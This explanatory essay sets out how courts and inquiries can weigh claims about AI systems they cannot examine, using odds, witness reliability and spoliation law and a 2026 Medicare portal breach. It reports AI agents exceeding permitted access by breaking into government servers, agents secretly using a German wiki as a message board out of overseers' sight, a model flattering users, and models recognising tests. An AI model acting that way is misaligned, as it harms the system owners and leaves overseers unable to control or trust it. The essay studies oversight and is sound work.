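# Secret and Missing AI Systems as Evidence: How to Judge Claims about a Dangerous System Nobody Can Show

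## Claims about AI systems that outsiders cannot examine

Courts, regulators and parliamentary committees sometimes have to decide whether a dangerous AI system exists, or whether it caused some harm, without being able to examine it. Its developer may keep it private, or may have since altered it, shut it down or deleted it. It may never have existed. Decision-makers then have to rely on testimony, stored records, traces on other people's computers, and the fact that the system is missing. Lawyers and arms inspectors have long faced the same problem with documents and weapons. A trained AI model, however, is a set of files, which its holder can copy, change or erase without outsiders noticing.

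On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an AI agent (a system that can act by itself, for instance by browsing websites and running code) had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent belonged to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. Albanese said it had accessed non-public files without authorisation and got around blocks, but he did not explain how. OpenAI replied that its models had taken actions the company did not intend, but it did not specify which actions. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that, two days after the announcement, neither side had released the agent's logs.

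Martin's newsroom instead checked old copies of the website in the Internet Archive. The portal's code sent anyone who asked for the statistics to a guest entrance that needed no password. The internal file names that Albanese mentioned may have appeared in that public code. The files that the agent supposedly wrote to the server may have been chart images, which the portal produced whenever a visitor asked for a chart. If so, the agent did little more than read a website.

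That reading became less plausible as more of the correspondence came out. ABC News, the Australian broadcaster, obtained the 10 September email in which OpenAI had notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, had read parts of internal program files, and had created a small test file and read it back. Guest access would explain how a visitor gets in without a password, but not why the server would carry out that visitor's instructions, and a test file is not a chart image. Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November show that Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that a vulnerability existed. But the public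 account still relies heavily on OpenAI's word for whether the agent used the vulnerability and what it did inside. Outsiders could not run the model to check because, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) noted, it was unreleased and OpenAI was evaluating it at the time.

### The terms of such a dispute

The artefact is the AI system itself as physical evidence: its weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), its code and the configuration in which it ran. Configuration is easy to overlook, but Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, count the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools) as parts of an agent. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led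 it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An examiner who had only Grok's weights could have missed the cause.

A transcript is the stored record of an agent's reasoning text, its actions and the outputs it received during a run. It can still exist after the model is gone, but it covers only that run, and the holder of the system usually made the transcript and keeps it.

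The claimant is the party that says a system exists, has a capability or did something. An oversight body is any court, regulator, parliamentary committee or appointed investigator that must reach a finding. The burden of proof determines which party loses if nobody establishes a point, and the standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before the body treats it as established. Civil courts in English-speaking countries generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Evidence that is sufficient for a regulator's finding can therefore be too weak for a conviction.

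### Ways for a system to be absent

A developer withholds a system when it keeps running it without releasing it to the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. It locks a system away when it stops using it and restricts access to its files. The standard example of a locked-away system is an internal prototype that, according to Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

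An update also makes the earlier version of a system unavailable, but less obviously. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, one of its main models, and the new version flattered its users. The name stayed the same, so a complaint about an answer from before that date and a test run after it would have concerned different systems. OpenAI was unsure of the cause, but suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together produced the flattery. Retirement is more obvious because the developer takes the model out of service, though the weights may be stored for years.

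The last two cases are a system whose holder has deleted every copy and a system that nobody ever built. An outsider who asks to see either one gets the same answer, that no copy exists.

These differences determine what an oversight body can usefully ask for. It can order a developer to produce a withheld or locked-away system. If the system has been updated or retired, it can ask for a saved copy of the earlier version, if the developer kept one. It cannot obtain a system that was destroyed or never existed, and it then has to work out which of the two it is dealing with. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out that a provider may silently update or retire a model between the incident and the investigation. Unless a verifiable, dated record ties the behaviour to a particular version, investigators can only assume that the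 model they are examining is the one that caused the harm.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show how limited access weakens an investigation. An AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer has the weights and training data, and traces the behaviour with high confidence to corrupted training examples. The firm has only its logs, prompts and records of the assistant's actions, and reaches a conclusion with medium confidence. The regulator sees only inputs and outputs, learns that the developer has already updated the model, and cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the material it was given. The scheme is a proposal that has not been tested on a body of real investigations, but its ranking of the three parties by strength of evidence is hard to dispute. That ranking presents a difficulty, because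 the party with the best evidence is often the one under investigation.

### Reasons for secrecy

Developers and governments have respectable reasons for keeping a system out of sight, and each of them can also serve as cover.

The most obvious reason for withholding a system is the risk of misuse. Anyone who obtains a model that can break into computers can use it to do so, and a transcript of a successful break-in is close to a set of instructions. The hole in the portal was still open when OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, so publishing the logs that day would have shown others how to get in. This reason weakens once the owner has fixed the hole. It is also convenient for the developer, because calling a model too dangerous to show advertises the model and avoids a test of it.

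Another worry is security, since someone might steal the weights or learn where a government's defences are weak. Each additional person or machine with access to the weights makes theft more likely. But the date of an incident or a list of the organisations it affected would not help a thief copy the model. Governments also withhold information. After its rapid review of the Medicare incident, Australia published 18 recommendations but not the findings or the report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which relayed the Guardian's reporting. Protecting weak points in government networks would be a good reason to withhold them. Embarrassment would be another possible reason, because OpenAI's email had sat unread in a public inbox for almost 36 hours and the prime minister's office took nine days to hear of it.

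Trade secrets cover the training data, the code and often the reasoning text, because these could help a competitor. The same files may also contain users' personal data. Ezell and colleagues observe that public databases of AI incidents, which depend on voluntary reports, usually lack an agent's reasoning text for reasons like these, although it may be the best clue to what went wrong. Trade secrecy justifies keeping a file from rivals, but it is a much weaker reason to keep the file from an investigator who is bound to confidentiality. A company that decides alone what counts as secret will tend to define it broadly.

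Legal exposure can also keep a company quiet. Australian departments are considering an offence of failing to prevent serious harm by AI systems, and a company facing that prospect can reasonably want to establish the facts before it speaks. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave roughly this explanation for the delay to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, saying the company had wanted to understand more first. But silence can also prevent an investigation. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, published by HeadTopics, reports that the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The planned rules are expected to give some protection to companies that report promptly, which would make silence less attractive.

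Sometimes a company does not disclose what its AI systems have done. OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board, and the company kept quiet about it for weeks (Nolan, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026). Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The day after their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). When a US senator demanded answers from the company that week, he had to base his questions on the researchers' findings (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that notifying anyone was at their own discretion (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after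 OpenAI breach*). Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, complained in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* that "we're relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening".

### Six claims inside one sentence

The statement "We had a dangerous autonomous system, it attacked someone, and we have deleted it" contains six claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

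| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The system exists, or existed | The weights; records of the computing power and staff that went into training; people who used it |
| It is the system described | Version records that tie the name to particular weights and a particular configuration |
| It can do what the claimant says | Tests under known conditions |
| It did a particular act | Transcripts; logs on the affected computers; traces held by third parties |
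| It acted without human direction | The instructions it received; its reasoning text; records of who had access |
| It is now gone | Deletion records; an inventory of copies; inspection of storage |

Nobody disputes that the system in the Medicare case exists, but it needs to be identified carefully. Information Age describes an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so trying the same request on ChatGPT would reveal very little about it. Claims about what a system can do and what it did also need separate evidence. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", so it could be real and still show no great skill. Martin cites evidence from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, which linked agents from the same swarms to genuine attack techniques used against other sites in May and June, such as slipping database commands into a website's input fields. This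 is good evidence of what the agents could do and were inclined to do, but weaker evidence of what one of them did to Medicare on a particular morning.

Somebody started OpenAI's agent by asking it to research medical spending, but it is unclear whether anybody told it to break in. No one has claimed that the model is gone.

The whole sentence is true only if all six claims are true. Even if each claim is 90 per cent probable given the ones before it, the probability that all six are true is only about 53 per cent (0.9⁶).

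### Asserting a danger and denying one

A party that claims a dangerous system exists but cannot produce it lacks what would have been its best evidence. If that party bears the burden of proof, it loses unless other evidence makes up for the missing system. The system's absence helps a party that denies the danger, because nobody can run the system to show that the denial is false. Who controlled the system also matters. An employee who says her company built something dangerous probably never had the weights to show, whereas the company had them or could have kept them.

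At the October hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no case like OpenAI's, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic held those transcripts and ran the search itself, so the strength of its denial depends on how likely that search was to catch such a case. OpenAI says it learnt of the June breach only in August, during a review of billions of agent runs. If the committee had asked in July, OpenAI could have honestly but wrongly denied the breach. The committee could not have counted on the victim to correct the denial either. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported.

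A single party can also make both alarming and reassuring claims about its own system. OpenAI said that its agent had got into the portal, and also that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Only the second claim served OpenAI's interests, though both came from the same internal review. An oversight body therefore has to ask, for each claim, who gains from it and who holds the proof.

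### Weighing evidence by odds

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should shift a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Odds of 1 to 20 mean a probability of 1 in 21, or a little under 5 per cent. Prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it. Evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however dramatic it seems.

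Invented figures can illustrate how much weight to give the vulnerability that Services Australia confirmed. Suppose the agency had a 90 per cent chance of finding such a vulnerability if the agent broke in as OpenAI described, and a 30 per cent chance if it did not, since a model might find a weakness without using it. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3, so a committee that began at even odds should move to 3 to 1, a 75 per cent probability that the agent broke in as described.

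A committee can multiply the likelihood ratios from several pieces of evidence, but it has to work out each ratio given the evidence it has already counted. OpenAI's email in September and Kwon's testimony in October both rely on the company's own review. If the committee has already counted the email, it should give the testimony a ratio not far above 1 on the same point, to avoid counting the review twice.

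Suppose a developer tells an inquiry that its agent attacked an outside system without being instructed to, and that the developer then deleted the model. The inquiry puts the prior odds that the agent made an uninstructed attack at 1 to 20. The 20 covers every other explanation: nothing happened, an employee gave the order, another program was responsible, or the developer invented the story to impress investors. The deletion is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. The prior is an assumption, and an inquiry in late 2026 could defend a higher one, given that OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving misaligned agents.

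Starting from odds of 1 to 20, the inquiry needs a combined likelihood ratio above 20 to make the attack more likely than not. To reach a probability of 95 per cent, or odds of 19 to 1, it needs a ratio of 380. One piece of evidence with a ratio of 5 raises the odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. A second piece of the same strength raises the probability to about 56 per cent if it is independent of the first, and four such independent pieces raise it above 95 per cent.

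## How much a witness's word is worth

Much of the evidence about a system nobody can show comes from people who built it, ran it or read its logs. A witness's statement supports a claim only if the witness would be more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose an inquiry puts the odds that a company's agent attacked an outside system without instructions at 1 to 20, and then one of the company's engineers tells the inquiry that it did. If the attack happened, the chance that an engineer in her position would say so might be 0.6, since some would keep quiet. If it didn't happen, the chance might be 0.1, since some engineers misread logs and some hold grudges. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.1, or 6, which raises the odds to 6 to 20, a probability of about 23 per cent.

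The attack is still unlikely. The inquiry would gain little by making engineers more willing to talk, because even if every engineer who knew of an attack reported it, the ratio would only rise to 10. If the inquiry could instead cut the chance of a false report from 0.1 to 0.01, the ratio would be 60 and the probability of an attack 75 per cent. Most of its questions should therefore be about what could have led her to say this if it were false.

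A witness can be wrong without lying. David Schum, an American scholar of evidence, pointed out in *The Evidential Foundations of Probabilistic Reasoning* (1994) that a witness may believe what she expected to see instead of what she saw, or may have observed badly. A committee that asks only whether an engineer seems honest does not check for either error.

Suppose the engineer briefs a colleague, who tells the inquiry the same story. He would probably repeat it whether or not she was right, so the chance of his repeating it might be 0.95 if the story is true and 0.9 if it is false. The ratio is about 1.06, which raises the probability that the story is true from 23 to 24 per cent. A colleague who had reached the same conclusion independently, with a ratio of 6, would have raised it to 64 per cent.

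### Questions to ask about a witness

A witness who saw something is usually worth more than one who heard about it, because each retelling is another chance for error. Jason Kwon of OpenAI told the Australian committee on 6 October that the company had found no further incidents involving Australian websites. Information Age reports that OpenAI was using its own AI models to help search about 50 petabytes of data for such incidents. The accuracy of Kwon's statement therefore depended on how well the software searched and how well staff read the results, and he could have honestly repeated a mistake made at either step.

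People seldom invent things that harm them. US Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) therefore lets a court hear an unavailable person's out-of-court statement if it was so damaging to that person's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited the rule to the parts of a statement that are themselves damaging, so confessing to a crime doesn't make the parts of the confession that shift blame onto someone else more credible.

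The same division is useful for company testimony. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told British MPs on 13 October that the company had scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*, he said that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough with alignment, which is how closely a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. This admission reflects badly on OpenAI's product, but he then offered the decision as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously, which serves the company. The admission gave MPs no additional reason to believe that claim. Even the admission is only partly against OpenAI's interest, because the claim about safety depends on it.

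A detail makes testimony stronger if a liar would not have known it and the listener can check it. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a weakness in the agency's own server, so the agency could test the claim without OpenAI's help. According to Information Age's timeline, the agency's security staff confirmed the weakness the day after they began checking, with help from penetration testers, who break into systems to find weaknesses. If OpenAI had invented the weakness, it would have expected to be caught within the week.

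Witnesses may not be independent even if they never speak to each other, because they may rely on the same records. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data and documents so it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. METR made its own judgement, but it relied on Anthropic's records, so any error in them would probably have carried over into METR's finding.

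The public version also has redactions. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf to give MPs the full text, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The request seems reasonable, since the committee does not compete with the company, and the stated objection was that the material could help competitors.

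A track record is only useful for judging the same kind of claim. OpenAI's technical description of the Medicare weakness held up, which is a reason to take its next technical notice seriously. Its record of volunteering bad news promptly is much worse, so its silence about an incident is weak evidence that there was none. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also testified on 13 October, published a 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which anyone can now score. A good score would support his predictions about AI, but would have little bearing on whether OpenAI blocked a particular paper.

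Witnesses can have several motives to exaggerate. A frightening model attracts publicity, and investors may take the danger as a sign that the model is powerful. Fear can also help a company bargain over rules. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the US competition regulators, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for regulation. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports his warning that this could look like "moat digging", or using rules to keep rivals out. Critics of the companies have interests too. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, and his fellow witness Steven Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards. Both organisations' work matters more if AI is dangerous.

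A company can also blame a machine for its staff's mistakes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes Kwon's opening statement that the models accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". That may be true, but people at OpenAI chose to run an agent without the usual safeguards and to let it reach the internet. Companies have more familiar motives to minimise a danger, since they want to avoid fines, lawsuits and lost customers. One company can have both sets of motives at once, because it may want to tell investors that its model is powerful and regulators that it is under control.

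A witness's motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false, but it can make her word weaker evidence. Suppose someone who campaigns for regulation would warn of a danger with probability 0.95 if it were real and 0.8 if it were imaginary. Her warning then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, so it should raise our confidence in the danger only slightly.

### Hume and the improbable report

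The philosopher David Hume argued in "Of Miracles", a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), that a wise person weighs a report against all the experience that contradicts it. Testimony could establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Hume did not use odds, but in those terms a report makes an event more likely than not only if the report's likelihood ratio is greater than the prior odds against the event. The engineer's ratio of 6 fell short because the odds against her story were 20 to 1. Hume added that people enjoy wonders and like to pass them on, so false reports of strange events are especially common.

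A report that an AI agent broke into a server is more like Hume's example of frost than like a report of a miracle. In the example, an Indian prince who had only ever lived in a hot climate refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince was wrong but had reasoned correctly from what he knew. Frost was outside his experience but did not contradict it. A few years ago, an official who had never seen an autonomous agent misbehave was in a similar position. She should have been slow to believe the first report, but she should also have noticed how little her own experience covered.

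The main reply to Hume came from Richard Price, the Welsh minister and mathematician who had arranged the publication of Bayes's theorem. In *Four Dissertations* (1767) he pointed out that people often rightly believe reports of very improbable events, such as a newspaper's report of which lottery ticket won. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and a newspaper prints the wrong winner 1 per cent of the time. It reports that ticket 427,316 won. The prior odds against that ticket were almost a million to one. But if another ticket won, the newspaper must have made a mistake and printed this number rather than any of the nearly one million other wrong ones, which has a probability of about 1 in 100 million. The likelihood ratio is about 99 million, and the posterior odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the report.

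The result changes if the holder of ticket 427,316 announces that he has won. Suppose he would certainly say so if he had won, and would falsely say so 1 per cent of the time if he had not. He is as honest as the newspaper is accurate, but his lie would always be about this ticket. His announcement is therefore only 100 times more likely if he won than if he lost, and the odds against him are still 10,000 to 1. A developer who tells investors that its secret model is too powerful to release is much like the ticket holder. An employee with nothing to gain who names a server, a date and a file is closer to the newspaper.

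Charles Babbage, the designer of early mechanical computers, extended the reply in *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1837) by arguing that enough independent witnesses can overcome any finite improbability. If the prior odds are a million to one against an event, eight independent witnesses with a ratio of 6 each make it more likely than not, because 6⁸ is about 1.7 million. The philosopher John Earman used modern probability theory to defend this general argument in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000).

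The mathematics is correct, but independent witnesses are very hard to find. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that, if the event never happened, some common source such as a mistaken internal memo would lead every witness to report it anyway. Their combined likelihood ratio can then never exceed 100, however many witnesses there are. Price and Babbage showed that testimony can overcome any degree of improbability, but Hume's suspicion of crowds of witnesses still holds in practice, particularly if the witnesses all worked for the same company and read the same messages.

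### When talk costs nothing

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed motives more precisely in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). They studied how much an informed party can tell a decision-maker when the two want somewhat different things, nobody can check the message, and sending it brings no direct gain or loss.

In their standard example, adapted here to AI, a model's danger is a number between 0 and 1. Every value is equally likely, and only the developer knows the true one. The regulator wants restrictions that match the danger. The developer wants them lower by a fixed amount, *b*, which the regulator knows. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the restrictions imposed and the ones it wants.

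The developer cannot credibly report the exact danger. If the regulator believed exact reports, the developer would always subtract *b*, and the regulator would learn to add it back. Crawford and Sobel proved that the developer can credibly report only which of a few ranges the danger falls in. There can be at most *N* ranges, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

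If *b* is 0.1, there are at most two ranges, with the boundary at 0.7. The developer says "high" if the danger is above 0.7, and the regulator sets restrictions at 0.85, the middle of that range. Otherwise the developer says "low" and the regulator sets them at 0.35. A developer whose model has a danger of exactly 0.7 would like restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. If *b* falls to 0.05, three ranges become possible. If *b* is 0.25 or more, the developer's statements carry no information. For any *b*, there is also an equilibrium in which the regulator ignores everything the developer says, so useful talk is possible when the conflict of interest is small, but it is not guaranteed.

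"Low" covers everything from 0 to 0.7, while "high" covers a much narrower range, so the regulator learns very little from reassurance by a party that wants lenient rules. The pattern reverses for a campaigner who wants rules stricter than the danger warrants, whose reassurance is more precise than their alarm. This is a reason to listen closely when people concede points against their own side.

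Real hearings do not quite fit the model. A witness who misleads a parliamentary committee risks being in contempt of parliament, and logs may later surface that disprove his testimony. Both risks discourage lying, at least about past events. The model fits best when a witness offers general assurances such as "we take safety seriously", which logs cannot disprove.

### Nuclear threats without a visible bomb

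The United States government has had to judge claims about hidden nuclear devices since at least 1970, when a 14-year-old boy threatened Orlando, Florida, with a hydrogen bomb. He demanded a million dollars and enclosed a drawing. In 1974 someone demanded $200,000 by letter to prevent a nuclear explosion in Boston. After the muddled response to that hoax, the government created the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, whose members look for radiation. Because searching a city is slow and expensive, someone first had to decide whether a threat was credible.

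From 1977, a programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, assessed the credibility of nuclear threats. The Department of Energy funded the programme, and its assessors advised the FBI, which led the investigations. Weapons specialists judged whether the device described in a message could work and whether the writer understood it. Other assessors considered whether the writer could have obtained the material and carried out the plan. Behavioural specialists studied the wording for signs of how determined the writer was. Press accounts say that staff also compared messages with published material, including spy novels, to see whether the writer had copied the technical parts.

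A 1979 case shows why this separation is useful. The manager of General Electric's nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, received a demand for $100,000 with a sample of uranium powder. The sender claimed to have two containers of the powder, and the plant found that they were missing. The FBI arrested a contractor's temporary employee. He had threatened to scatter the powder, which was not enriched enough to make a bomb. The sample was excellent evidence that he had the uranium, but not that he could cause a nuclear explosion.

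It is hard to judge the assessors' accuracy from the published record. A commonly repeated count is about 125 nuclear threats since 1975, with about 30 deployments of the search team, all of them false alarms. According to a Department of Energy description, more than 60 nuclear extortion threats have been assessed since 1978. The two counts start from different dates and probably include different kinds of message. If each deployment followed one of the 125 threats, officials took roughly a quarter of the hoaxes seriously enough to send the search team. These figures can't show how often the assessors would have dismissed a real bomb, because as far as the public knows there has never been one.

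The false alarms do not show that the programme worked badly, because sending a team to a hoax does much less harm than ignoring a real bomb. It makes sense to search even when the probability is low. Similarly, an oversight body can order a precaution on a 5 per cent probability that an AI system is dangerous, as long as it does not write in its report that the danger exists.

AI regulators could build the record of accuracy that the nuclear programme lacks, because some of the alarming claims they receive are true. An auditor could take a random sample of the notices that OpenAI has sent to more than 100 organisations, ask each recipient to check its own systems, and publish how many notices were accurate.

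### The October hearings

On 6 October the Australian committee heard company executives. A week later the British MPs heard former insiders and then, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), immediately put their evidence to executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The British order was sensible because the executives had to respond to particular allegations. But the witnesses at both hearings mixed what they knew with what they promised or expected, and those need to be judged differently.

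Kokotajlo gave some evidence of the first kind. He told MPs that he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that some internal research and forecasts had been blocked from publication (Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). Only he knows what he felt, but drafts and emails could show whether anyone blocked the research. Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous". He left in late 2024 and conceded that the culture might have changed since. This concession makes him more believable about the period he saw but limits his evidence about 2026.

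Officials can also be good witnesses to the limits of their own institutions. Henry de Zoete, director of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, told MPs that the institute does not certify models and cannot stop a company from releasing one (Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026)). A developer that mentions the institute's testing should therefore not imply that its model passed.

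Kwon's account of the Medicare delay also contained dates. The documents that the Australian government later tabled record that OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September, which the agency can confirm from its inbox. They also give 12 August as the date by which OpenAI had documented the breach internally. That date can only have come from OpenAI, so the government document is not independent evidence for it. KBC reported Kwon's claim that new real-time monitoring had let OpenAI alert the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours. This claim is easier to test, because the New South Wales government knows when the message arrived and may be able to establish from its own logs when the agent arrived.

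How much Dave Orr's denial on behalf of Anthropic is worth depends on how well the company searched. Suppose, using invented figures, that there was a 20 per cent chance beforehand that one of Anthropic's agents had got into an Australian government system. If the search would have caught such a break-in 70 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 7 per cent. If it would have caught one only 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 17 per cent. Anthropic could measure the search's catch rate by planting known break-ins among its transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

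Other statements were assurances. Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told MPs, "For our deployed models, we think they are safe." This is an opinion, and it doesn't cover models that Anthropic runs only internally, which are the hardest for outsiders to examine. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that he also said Anthropic would withdraw a model if a security agency presented convincing evidence of danger. Duff Gordon said OpenAI could halt a model's training or deployment if it controlled the model, but both men acknowledged that their companies do not always have control when another company hosts it.

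Developers also promised not to release unsafe models. However, the companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. A company that decides what counts as unsafe can release any model without breaking that promise. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in British safeguards.

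Booth-Smith made one claim that outsiders could at least partly check. He said Mythos, the model Anthropic had withheld from the public, was finding "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month". The figure is alarming and makes the product look good, so it needs more checking than most. The maintainers of the affected software could count the reports they received and say how many described real weaknesses.

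### Warnings from people who left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a post warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His warning was part of the background to the 13 October hearing, though UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) does not list him among the witnesses. He told Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*).

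*Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon had nothing to gain financially from leaving. Without shares in Anthropic, he would not profit if investors took his warning as a sign of the company's power. Giving up money is a good sign that he is sincere, since someone who did not believe the warning would be less likely to do so, but it does not show that he is right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

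Coxon's most informative statements are less dramatic than his headline warning. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried about what pressure to win would lead to. He was trying to raise the alarm and would have had good reason to report such a compromise, so his statement counts in Anthropic's favour, though only for the part of the company he saw in four months. He also said that models recognising when they were being tested had become a routine part of the work. He could observe this directly, and others could check it against test records.

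His claim that AI developers "earnestly believe" the technology could kill everyone is about other people's opinions. A survey could measure those opinions, but they would be evidence of what developers fear, not of what any system has done. One former OpenAI researcher at the British hearing had even less direct knowledge when he repeated an Anthropic employee's talk of a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity. MPs could not question the employee or find out the basis for the figure. Kokotajlo's description of the industry's risk tolerance as "catastrophically high" is a judgement by someone with relevant experience. It could justify an investigation, but not a finding that a particular system exists.

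The small number of such witnesses does not show that few employees are worried. Former employees told the committee that contractual restrictions and financial disincentives discourage staff from speaking. If most staff would keep quiet whether or not they had seen something dangerous, their silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

A witness's predictions can be checked later. Coxon told the BBC's Newsnight that he expected a "large, large number of hacking incidents" in 2027, some of them extremely severe, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He gave no threshold, so almost any bad year could seem to prove him right. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Many people who disagree with Coxon about extinction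 would also expect more hacking in 2027, so an increase would be little evidence for his other claims.

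## What follows when the system is missing or destroyed

An inquiry that cannot examine an AI system has to decide whether the system's absence is itself evidence. That depends mostly on who lost the system, when and why. Spoliation is the legal term for the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. An adverse inference is a conclusion that a court draws against a party for failing to produce evidence.

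### The goldsmith and the missing jewel

In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweeper's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The goldsmith's apprentice pretended to weigh it and took out the stones. The master offered the boy three halfpence, but he refused and asked for the jewel back. They returned only the empty socket. The boy sued but could not prove the quality of the missing jewel. The Chief Justice of the King's Bench told the jury to presume that it was of the best quality and award damages on that basis, unless the goldsmith produced it and showed that it was worse.

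The boy's testimony and the empty socket were evidence that the jewel existed, so the jury had to presume only its quality. According to the case report reprinted in LAG's *Desert island judgments Armory v Delamirie*, jewellers testified about the value of the finest jewel that would fit the socket, so the size of the socket limited the damages. An inquiry into a deleted AI model can limit its inference in a similar way. If records show how much computing power the developer used for training, the inquiry can presume that the model was as capable as the best models trained with that much power, but no more capable.

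A modern court first asks whether the party had a duty to keep the evidence. *Amended Rule 37(e)*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, explains that in the United States the duty applies once a lawsuit is pending or reasonably foreseeable. A developer that deletes an old model in January does not breach this duty if nobody could have foreseen a lawsuit before March. On 3 August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states asked OpenAI to preserve all materials relating to the unreleased model involved, and warned of spoliation sanctions. That request makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that it foresaw no lawsuit.

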